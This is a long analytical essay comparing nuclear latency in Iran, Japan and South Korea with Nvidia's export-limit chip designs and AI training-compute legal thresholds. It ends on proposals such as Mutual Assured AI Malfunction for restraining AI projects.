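Brewer thinks Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 even as its ability to build a bomb grew. Its program was advanced enough to alarm its enemies, and so poorly protected that they were tempted to attack it. Iran also made threats in 2024 that Israel ignored, which left it with a bad choice between starting to build a bomb and showing that it had been bluffing.

This argument is strongest for June 2025, when the nuclear program was the main target, but it explains Iran's wider troubles less well. Iran's allies and air defenses were collapsing over the same two years, mostly for reasons that had little to do with uranium. When Iran was attacked again in 2026, it had much less latency than before. A country with the same enemies and military losses might have been attacked even without a nuclear program, though probably not so soon.

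Some Iranians draw the opposite lesson, that hedging failed because Iran never finished the bomb. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament called for nuclear weapons. The next month Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defense minister, he would support building a bomb. Supporters of a bomb compare North Korea, which nobody has invaded, with Iraq and Libya, whose rulers gave up their programs and were later overthrown. Mostafa Najafi, a commentator close to the Revolutionary Guards, argues that staying at the threshold attracts attacks without deterring them as an actual weapon would.

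They may be right about what an arsenal would do, but Iran would first have had to build one. In the 1990s it had no working enrichment plant, and opponents of the government exposed its secret nuclear sites in 2002. By 2025 Israeli intelligence had penetrated the program deeply. Iran's chance of being caught and bombed was probably well above 36 percent, the highest risk at which a dash is worthwhile in the earlier model when the prize is 10.

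Other Iranians doubt that a few bombs would help. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior adviser in the Revolutionary Guards, pointed out in November 2025 that nuclear-armed states, including Israel, India and Pakistan, have all come under attack. INSS replies that a bomb might still deter an attempt to destroy a government, even if it doesn't prevent smaller attacks. The commentator Davud Heshmati argued that Iran would also need weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, and it has none.

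A third view is that hedging worked for two decades and failed only when conditions changed. Iran suspended its organized weapons program in 2003, and nobody openly bombed its enrichment plants until 2025. In that time it went from having a few test centrifuges to being very close to a bomb. This led to sanctions, sabotage and the deaths of several scientists, but Iran avoided a war.

However, Hezbollah's rockets and Iran's missiles, rather than Iran's nuclear latency, may have kept the peace. Israel attacked after both had been greatly weakened. On this reading, Iran's conventional forces protected the nuclear program, much as North Korea's artillery protected Yongbyon, and the program did little to protect Iran. The two decades would then show that a well-defended state can hedge for a long time.

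Abdolrasool Divsallar, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, goes further and argues that Iran never had the means to make nuclear deterrence work. In a lecture that INSS summarizes, he lists what Iran would need: quick decisions at the top, conventional forces able to hold off an attack while it assembled a bomb, a willingness to bear the economic cost, allies who would shield it, and good intelligence about what would provoke its enemies. He argues that Iran lacks all of these, so he expects it not to build a bomb.

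INSS is less sure, because Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, may not share his father's preference for stopping at the threshold, and the Revolutionary Guards have gained influence. But the war also gave Iran's leaders reason to value their ability to close the Strait of Hormuz. Mohsen Rezaei, who now heads the Supreme National Security Council, has said that the strait is worth more than dozens of atomic bombs. Closing it did not prevent the war or the July strikes, but it harmed the United States in a way the nuclear program never had.

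INSS recommends that Israel and the United States convince Iran's leaders that building a bomb would endanger their government's survival. That threat is now harder to make work. Schelling observed that a threat restrains people only if holding back keeps them safe, and in February 2026 Israel and the United States tried to overthrow Iran's government even though it had not built a bomb.

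## Japan, South Korea and the wider record of latent states

At the end of 2025, Japan had about 9.9 metric tons of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about 1,240 bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per bomb. Iran had enough enriched uranium for about 11 bombs when Israel attacked it in June 2025. No country has attacked Japan's nuclear plants. The United States, which joined the attack on Iran, has given Japan standing permission since 1988 to extract plutonium from American-supplied fuel.

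South Korea, also an American ally, has no such permission. It runs more than 25 power reactors but has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, largely because Washington has opposed them since the 1970s.

### Japan's plutonium and plants

Japan's power companies sent spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing, and most of the resulting plutonium is still there. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, lists 21.7 tons in Britain and 12.8 in France, out of a total of 44.4. The total was 45.7 tons at the end of 2018, according to The Japan Times (2019). Japan neither extracted nor used any plutonium in 2025, but the stock inside the country grew by 1.3 tons because that much arrived from France as finished reactor fuel.

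This plutonium is usable in a bomb but poorly suited to one. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, the isotopes that best sustain a chain reaction, make up only about two-thirds of the domestic stock. The other isotopes give off heat and stray neutrons that complicate a weapon's design. Most of the stock is also blended with uranium oxide, so Japan would first have to separate the two, which is much easier than reprocessing spent fuel.

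Japan also has a centrifuge plant at Rokkasho, in the north, that enriches uranium for power reactors. Next to it is a reprocessing plant that has been under construction since 1993. Its owner has postponed completion more than two dozen times, most recently to fiscal 2026, according to *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* (The Nation, Thailand). At full capacity, the reprocessing plant could extract about 8 tons of plutonium a year, enough for a thousand bombs.

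The IAEA inspects all of these sites. In June 2026 it concluded that Japan's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use and reported that it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

Nobody can measure the plutonium in a large plant exactly. In 2025 Japan's reprocessing facilities recorded 3.2 kilograms less than expected, even though they extracted none that year. The Cabinet Office says such gaps can come from measurement errors or from material that sticks to equipment. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that a gap of 206 kilograms had accumulated over 25 years at its older reprocessing plant in Tokai, and later attributed most of it to waste and radioactive decay. At Rokkasho's full output, a 1 percent error would be 80 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors also use cameras and seals, but gaps of this size could still worry a government that distrusted Japan.

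The public also gets less detail than it used to. Matsukubo complains in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* that since late 2022 the authorities have combined two operators' holdings instead of listing them by facility.

### Does Japan hedge on purpose?

Some Japanese officials have wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan stay non-nuclear for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister who later became prime minister, argued for keeping nuclear power partly because it would let Japan build a warhead quickly.

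The plutonium program also fits its civil purpose badly, which is one of Bowen and Moran's tests for hedging. Japan planned to use the plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume, but it gave up on its prototype in 2016. Ordinary reactors can use some of it in mixed fuel, but none in Japan loaded any in 2025.

Japan has practical reasons to continue anyway. It imports nearly all its fuel, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy* defends reprocessing as a way to use uranium more efficiently and reduce the volume and toxicity of waste. Storing spent fuel is the more urgent problem. The Rokkasho plant already holds 2,968 tons, which the local prefecture accepted on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. If the government canceled the plant, the prefecture could demand that the power companies take the fuel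 back. The companies would have little room for it because storage pools at many reactors are 80 to 90 percent full, according to Jiji Press' *1,450 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Newly Generated in Japan* (2026).

A Japanese government would struggle to persuade voters to support building a bomb. Since 1967 governments have pledged not to possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country, and memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have kept that pledge popular. A law also restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. Public opposition helps explain why Japan has not built a bomb, but it doesn't account for the country's large plutonium stockpile.

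The American alliance has reduced Japan's need for a bomb and given Washington some control over the program. In 1977 President Carter tried to keep the Tokai plant from opening, then let it run under conditions. In 2014 Japan agreed to give up 331 kilograms of plutonium from a research facility, much of it weapons-grade, and shipped it to the United States two years later.

Japan probably built its plants for energy and kept them because closing them would cause so much trouble, though some leaders welcomed the military option they provided. A government seeking the shortest route to a bomb is unlikely to have left 78 percent of its plutonium in Europe or given away the part best suited to weapons. Cabinet papers showing that ministers defended Rokkasho on military grounds could change this judgment.

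### The same material in different hands

The table compares Japan's stock at home with what three other states had when they were attacked.

| Country and date | Material | Bombs' worth | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1981 | 12.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | 0.5 | Israeli strike |
| Syria, September 2007 | No known weapons-usable material | 0 | Israeli strike |
| Iran, June 2025 | 440.9 kg of uranium at 60% | 11.4 | Israeli and American strikes |
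| Japan, December 2025 | 9,911 kg of separated plutonium | About 1,240 | Inspections, with American consent |

If a set amount of nuclear material were enough to provoke an attack, Japan would have reached it decades ago. In the earlier example, a strike harms the enforcer by 30 units and a hostile bomb by 90. Suppose Washington put the chance of a Japanese bomb at 2 percent and thought it would be as harmful as a hostile one. It would expect to lose 1.8 units by waiting and 30 by striking. More plutonium would not change that decision unless it also made Washington think a bomb was more likely.

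A government's relations with the enforcer can change much faster than the government's nuclear equipment. The United States supported Iran's civil nuclear program under the Shah, until the 1979 revolution turned Iran into an enemy. A state therefore can't make itself safe just by staying below Japan's level of capability, and even Japan's safety depends on remaining a trusted ally.

### How Washington stopped South Korea

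In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions, about 20,000 troops, from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee doubted that the rest would stay, and he started a secret weapons program and negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France. India's nuclear test in May 1974 made American officials look harder at such purchases, and by early 1975 they believed that South Korea had begun the first stages of weapons development.

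U.S. officials concentrated on stopping the reprocessing plant. They held up financing for a power reactor, lobbied France and Canada, and warned Park that he was endangering the whole relationship, including American protection. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and canceled the French plant in January 1976. CIA analysts later concluded that Park had suspended the weapons work at the end of that year.

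South Korea under Park Chung-hee is one of the clearest cases of a trigger stopping a program. Park knew where the line was because American diplomats had told him. He changed course when they pressed him and would probably have continued otherwise.

But the threat had a weakness, because a protector can use the threat of leaving only while its ally still believes that it might stay. Park wanted a bomb because he feared that the Americans would leave, so carrying out the threat would have given him more reason to build one. South Korean interest in a bomb revived in 1977, when Carter planned to withdraw the remaining ground troops, a plan he suspended in 1979.

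South Korean scientists later did small experiments with the forbidden technologies. In 2004, after accepting broader inspections, South Korea told the IAEA that researchers at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 percent. A uranium bomb would take more than 100,000 times that amount. Others had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

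The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council, although it reported Iran in 2006. South Korea had corrected its declarations and cooperated, while Iran had hidden far larger facilities. South Korea's friends on the board may also have helped.

### What Washington agreed to in 2025 and 2026

South Korea's current nuclear agreement with the United States, which dates from 2015, bars South Korea from reprocessing spent fuel and from enriching uranium for military purposes, according to StratNews Global. The agreement also set up a joint commission to look for "appropriate options" for civil enrichment up to 20 percent (Davenport, 2026, *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*).

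Washington went further at a summit with South Korea on October 29, 2025. The White House said it "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, in a fact sheet quoted in *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials. This support is weaker than approval of a particular plant. Washington also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. At the same summit, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, according to The Korea Times (2026).

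In May 2026 South Korea published its plan to build submarines at home, fuel them with low-enriched uranium and launch the first in the mid-2030s. Davenport reads the plan as calling for South Korea to produce the fuel, while The Korea Times reports that Seoul wants to buy it from the United States.

A domestic enrichment plant would add more to South Korea's latency than bought fuel, because it could also make weapons-grade uranium. Bought fuel would give the country some uranium but no way to enrich more. Safeguards agreements let a state withdraw submarine fuel from normal inspections, so South Korea has promised to work out special arrangements with the IAEA.

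In November 2026 South Korea's defense procurement agency approved the basic strategy for its nuclear submarine project, but Washington had not agreed to supply the fuel. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the two governments had held one vice-ministerial consultation. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and a former South Korean vice defense minister, Shin Beom-chul, expected them to add constraints.

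In June, Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, had warned that South Korean talk of nuclear weapons could complicate the negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). An ally can thus face consequences for talking about nuclear weapons long before it has anything an enemy could bomb.

Washington could punish an actual South Korean weapons program in several ways. It could demand the return of nuclear material and equipment it had supplied, although Arms Control Today's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* notes that this would be hard to enforce and might come too late. South Korea also depends on imported reactor fuel, foreign trade, and American troops for protection against a nuclear-armed neighbor. Washington can apply these penalties in steps, which makes them easier to use than an air strike.

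South Korea's plans changed soon after the American limit did, which is what we would expect if the limit had been holding it back. But Seoul had wanted enrichment and nuclear submarines for many years, and it has so far built neither. If it gets permission and then builds up to the new limit, we will have much stronger evidence that the old one restrained it.

### What the statistical studies found

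*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) identified 31 countries that were able to build nuclear weapons at some point between 1939 and 2012. Ten of them went on to do so. The study compared how often countries with and without this capacity became targets of militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. It found preliminary evidence that latent states were targeted less often.

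Mehta and Whitlark concluded the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between latency and being the target of a violent dispute. Latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. *When personalism matters* (2024) suggests that earlier findings about who starts disputes conflict partly because the studies did not account for how far a single leader dominates each latent state.

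The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A latent state might face fewer threats and border incidents but just as many violent clashes. Neither result shows how likely an attack on a nuclear plant is, because most disputes between states have nothing to do with nuclear plants.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A program was more likely to be a target if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries had conflicting foreign policy interests. The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which implies a 95 percent range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. Past fighting therefore almost certainly raised the risk, but the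 size of the effect is unclear. Fox and colleagues reproduced the result in 2020 from the original data and code, which checks the calculation but not the choice of cases.

The study also found that fear of retaliation did not deter attackers. But it counts plans as well as attacks, so a government that prepares a strike and then backs down for fear of retaliation still counts as targeting the program. This may explain the apparent conflict with the North Korean crisis of 1994, when the danger to Seoul weighed heavily against a strike. The threat of retaliation may do much more to stop governments from launching an attack than from considering one.

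A later survey by Fuhrmann, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, found that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons had hit a non-democracy. Several democracies had considered building a bomb, including Australia, Britain, France and India. Pakistan did consider striking Indian nuclear sites in 1984. Many of the democracies were also American allies, so it is hard to tell whether their form of government or their alliances protected them.

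The survey uses Algeria as a comparison. Algeria was autocratic and unfriendly to Israel, and it may have wanted a bomb, but Israel never attacked it. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the fact that the two countries had not fought a major war against each other.

### Why selection makes the results hard to read

States decide whether to become latent partly based on the danger they expect. Suppose 100 countries could build an enrichment plant. Forty have a dangerous rival and a 50 percent chance of being attacked over some period, while the other 60 have a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that latency has no effect on these chances.

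If fear of provoking an attack keeps most endangered states from starting a nuclear program, perhaps 10 of the 40 endangered states become latent, along with 30 of the 60 safer ones. We would then expect attacks on 8 of the 40 latent states (20 percent) and 18 of the 60 non-latent states (30 percent). Latency would seem to protect states even though it had no effect on whether they were attacked.

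The bias can also run the other way. If danger leads states to seek latency, 30 of the 40 endangered states might acquire it, but only 10 of the 60 safer ones. Attacks would then hit 40 percent of latent states and 17 percent of the others, which would make latency appear to cause attacks.

Whitlark and Mehta (2019) give evidence for the second pattern in *Hedging Our Bets*. They found that rivalries, alliances and economic capacity drove states toward latency, while energy needs generally did not. Of the 32 latent states they counted, 10 built nuclear weapons, 17 had a weapons program but never built a weapon, and only 5 never had a program. They also found that the United States was more likely to cooperate with latent states whose programs were open, such as Japan after 1972.

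Researchers can adjust for rivalries and alliances they can observe, but what a government privately feared is much harder to adjust for. A newer analysis, Fuhrmann's *Reaping Rewards* (2024), examines how outcomes such as fatal disputes and American troop deployments change when a country first becomes latent. Comparing a state with its own past accounts for some of the differences between countries, but not for a new threat that both pushes the state toward latency and makes an attack more likely.

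No version of these data can include a state that considered building an enrichment plant but never started because it expected to be bombed. Such states may be the enforcer's greatest successes, but counting them would require records of programs that governments discussed and rejected.

### Reactions to the strikes on Iran

Some governments have changed their nuclear policies since June 2025, but it is hard to show that the strikes on Iran caused the changes.

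Saudi Arabia made its best-known threat before the strikes. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018, and again in 2023, that his country would build a bomb if Iran did. Since the strikes it has acted more cautiously, signing a defense pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025. Israel had bombed Qatar's capital earlier that month, which gave Saudi Arabia a more immediate reason to look for new protectors. The nuclear researcher Nour Eid calls the pact largely symbolic, because Pakistan gave no tangible military help when Iran later attacked Saudi infrastructure.

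Saudi Arabia has also sought American help with enrichment. In November 2025 the Trump administration sent Congress a report that would let it conclude a nuclear agreement without requiring Saudi Arabia to accept the IAEA's broader inspections. The United States thus moved the limit Saudi Arabia faces. Eid sees growing American tolerance for "friendly proliferation" and warns that today's partner could become an adversary, as Iran did.

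The evidence on Turkey is mostly speeches. The Wire reports that Turkish leaders have called it unfair that some countries may have nuclear weapons while others may not, a complaint they were making before the strikes. Turkey has no known enrichment or reprocessing plant.

South Korea has gone furthest in practice, with a published submarine plan, an approved procurement strategy and talks on enrichment. But its defense minister justifies the submarines as a way to track North Korea's, and South Korea had already started a secret submarine project in 2003, which it dropped the next year. American permission and North Korean weapons explain its recent steps better than the bombing of Iran does. Records showing that South Korea or Saudi Arabia asked the United States for more after June 2025 than before would be better evidence that the bombing had changed their plans.

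## AI chips and models built to fit under legal limits

American export limits on AI chips led to a much clearer case of building to a limit than any nuclear program has. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a license to sell its two best chips to China. By early November Nvidia had a substitute on the market that needed no license. Other laws regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, but there is no good evidence that developers stop just below those limits.

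### The limits of October 2022 and the A800

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so they need fast chips and fast connections between them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, set a limit for each in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a license for export to China only if it reached both limits.

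The first limit was a processing score of 4,800. The score is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. The second limit was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips. For both limits, BIS used the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

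Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and transferred 600 gigabytes a second, and both limits were deliberately set near those figures. Nvidia's notice to investors, reprinted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, described them as "roughly equivalent to the A100".

To make the A800, Nvidia slowed only the connections between chips. Lenovo, which sold servers containing the A800, listed its speed as 312 trillion operations a second, the same as the A100's, so it still exceeded the processing limit by 4 percent. But the link between A800s runs at 400 gigabytes a second, according to Nvidia's data sheet. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that customers could not program it to exceed the limit, according to The Express Tribune.

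The spokesperson also said production had begun in the third quarter, which means within about nine weeks of the government's letter. Nvidia had a strong reason to hurry, because about $400 million of Chinese sales in a single quarter were at stake, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. Nvidia later made a Chinese version of its faster H100 in the same way, called the H800, which kept the H100's processing speed but had a slower link.

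### The limits of October 2023 and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips outside the rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped transfer rate as a criterion, which Nvidia had designed its chips for China to satisfy. That change was enough to bring the A800 under the rule, because the chip already exceeded the performance threshold of 4,800.

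BIS also added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A data center chip now needed a license if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) said the density limit would "preempt future workarounds".

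The press release also announced a buffer zone for chips "just below the restricted threshold". Exporters had to notify BIS before sending these chips to China, and the government had 25 days to decide whether to require a license. For data center chips, the zone began at a score of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also fell below the buffer zone. Its reported speed gives a score of 2,368, 1.3 percent below 2,400. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100, about 814 square millimeters, and limited how much of its processing power customers could use, so the H20's density was only about 2.9. The chip would have fallen into the buffer zone if it had the same score on less than 740 square millimeters.

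The new rule also covered gaming cards that scored 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, listed it among the cards that now required an expedited license for China. Nvidia soon released a reduced version for China, the RTX 4090D, which scored about 4,700.

The table compares the chips with the limits that applied to them. The last two rows concern a rule that BIS issued in January 2026.

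| Chip | Relevant limit | Chip's specification | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 GB/s between chips | 400 GB/s | 33% |
| H800 | 600 GB/s between chips | 400 GB/s | 33% |
| H20 | Score of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| RTX 4090D | Score of 4,800 | About 4,700 | 2% |
| H200 | Score of 21,000 | 15,832 | 25% |
| AMD MI325X | Score of 21,000 | 20,800 | 1% |

The A800 and H800 were closer to the limit than they appear in the table, because the 600-gigabyte limit covered all of a chip's connections combined, while the 400-gigabyte figure counted only the link between Nvidia's own processors.

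### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

The H20 stayed under the published limits, but in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip needed a license after all. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and supplies it could no longer use, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). In July the government said it would grant licenses, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. By late October Nvidia had sold only about $50 million worth under license.

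In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, whose performance score is almost seven times that of the H20. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* attributes the decision to Nvidia's lobbying. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would deny licenses for such sales. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it would instead consider applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

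This rule left little reason to design another chip for China. For each product, the total processing power an exporter ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, so the limit for a chip sold only in China is zero. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* likewise concluded that the conditions ruled out China-only products. Exporters must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, whereas in 2022 BIS relied on the manufacturer's brochure.

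The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in August 2026 Nvidia forecast its next quarter's revenue without any sales of data center processors to China. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia would no longer ship licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

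A day earlier, BIS had announced a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips going to overseas data centers outside China that serve Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). CSET had pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could rent computing power they were not allowed to buy. Inquisitr reported a 90-day delay before the rule applies, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that it took effect on November 19.

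### Why Nvidia could build so close to the line

Nvidia faced almost none of the uncertainty that makes a state stop well below the level that provokes attack. It knew the numerical limit, and it designed the chip that BIS would measure. Under the earlier model, a state with so little uncertainty should stop just below the limit.

The chip case also meets the three tests for showing that a limit caused the restraint. Nvidia knew what the limit was, redesigned its products when the limit changed, and would otherwise have kept selling its best chips to China. Few of the nuclear cases meet even two of these tests as clearly.

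A chip can fall just below a limit without having been designed to fit it. AMD's MI325X scored within 1 percent of the 2026 limit, but AMD launched it in 2024, more than a year before BIS set that limit. BIS named the chip in the rule as an example of what it would consider, so it probably drew the line just above products it was willing to allow. An analyst who looked only at how close the H20 and the MI325X came to their limits might wrongly conclude that both were built to fit them.

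BIS could also respond to clustering much more easily than a government threatening an air strike could. It rewrote the limits a year after the A800 appeared, and in 2025 it stopped H20 sales with a letter. If a company builds exactly to a limit, even a small reduction can make its stock unsellable. Nvidia took the $4.5 billion charge because it had made so many chips for one set of rules. It would have risked less with a chip it could also have sold elsewhere at full price.

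### What the chip limits missed

The reduced chips remained useful because the limits covered only part of what makes a chip valuable. Opinions differed at first about Nvidia's A800, which the analyst Wayne Lam called a significant downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips, according to ETCentric. BIS's 2023 finding suggests the downgrade was less significant. Engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or calculate while they wait for it.

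The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, and wrote software specifically to work around the slower links between them. The model performed about as well as leading American models of the time.

The H20 was weak for training but good at running finished models. To produce each word or part of a word for a single user, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than processing speed. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 about 3,350. With a 70-gigabyte model, the H20 could produce at most 57 words or parts of words a second for one user and the H100 at most 48, even though the H20's processing score is only 15 percent of the H100's. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because it can then do more calculations each time it reads the parameters.

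The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed, but the 2026 rule did. Netanyahu's red line for Iran had a similar gap because it did not cover centrifuges. Smuggling restricted chips into China is different because it breaks the limit.

### Legal thresholds for training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same threshold as the two states and required developers to report models above it to the government.

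| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework | $1 million per violation |
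| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's was written to take effect a year later. Both define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Under these laws, a developer may cross the threshold but can be fined for neglecting the duties that then apply. In the EU, a developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does pose one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the EU threshold as the most concrete of several ways to identify risky models.

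### Is there a cluster of models below 10²⁵?

No published study appears to have tested whether unusually many models are trained with compute just below either threshold. The available counts cover models above the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reported that by April 2025 developers had released about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two with more than 10²⁶. It forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 165 models above the lower threshold (range 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one.

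These figures show that many developers were willing to cross the 10²⁵ threshold as the EU law approached, but the law's duties did not begin until August 2025. We can't tell from the figures whether other developers held back. If the number of models later falls short of the forecast, developers may have been avoiding the threshold, or they may have found ways to train with less compute.

A single model below a legal threshold is weak evidence that its developer meant to stay under it. Going by its published figures, DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. A shortage of chips and an efficient design explain the low figure better than European law does.

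Outsiders would also struggle to see a cluster if there were one. Most companies don't disclose the training compute of their commercial models, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes, so researchers rely on third-party estimates. If these are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have a 44 percent chance of appearing above the EU threshold. A tight cluster would therefore appear spread across both sides of the threshold.

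### Why developers may not stop there

For a leading developer, the duties cost little compared with what a larger model can earn. Doing 10²⁶ operations on chips like the H200, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than 1 percent of that. The EU's fine could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but a company can avoid it by doing the required tests and paperwork. The largest developers had published safety frameworks before these laws required them, so the laws added less work.

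A small developer near the EU threshold might decide differently. By the same arithmetic, training with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. If complying with the EU's rules cost another $2 million, a developer planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could save about $3.4 million in computing and compliance by cutting its training by about a tenth. A developer planning to use 3 × 10²⁵ would have to cut its training by two-thirds to avoid the same rules. If models do cluster just below the threshold, their developers had probably planned to go only slightly over it.

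Developers can also add capability without adding training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a frontier model below a threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding an existing model into a larger one
- letting the finished model do much more computation each time it answers

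The last of these is now common, and developers use it mainly because it makes models better at hard problems. *Beyond Training* found that none of the threshold laws it examined imposes any duty for computation done after training. A developer could therefore stay below 10²⁵ and give up less capability than one would expect from that number.

The EU threshold leaves another gap because it counts only floating-point operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting operations of any type, and California's law counts both integer and floating-point operations.

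Regulators could test for a cluster of models just below the threshold better than outside researchers can. But the EU requires developers to notify the Commission only about models above the threshold, so the Commission would have to ask for the training compute of smaller models, which the Act lets it do for most of them. It could then apply the test economists use for tax thresholds, and compare models trained before August 2025 with those trained later. Planning documents that show a developer cutting a training run to stay under the threshold would be stronger evidence than the counts of models. The Commission could also use its power to raise the threshold and see whether the cluster moved with it.

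## Would AI developers gather just below an enforcer's trigger?

Today's AI laws let a developer exceed a compute threshold if it accepts extra duties. Some proposals would instead stop the developer by treaty, sabotage or force. Developers would probably gather just below a fixed limit on training compute, because they could measure how close they were. If the limit were a rival government's private judgment of what is dangerous, developers would be more likely to stop at scattered points, hide their work or race.

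### Three proposed enforcers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to restrain one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centers. They are mainly concerned with projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They set no numerical threshold for sabotage. Each government would decide for itself which projects were destabilizing, using espionage or agreed inspections.

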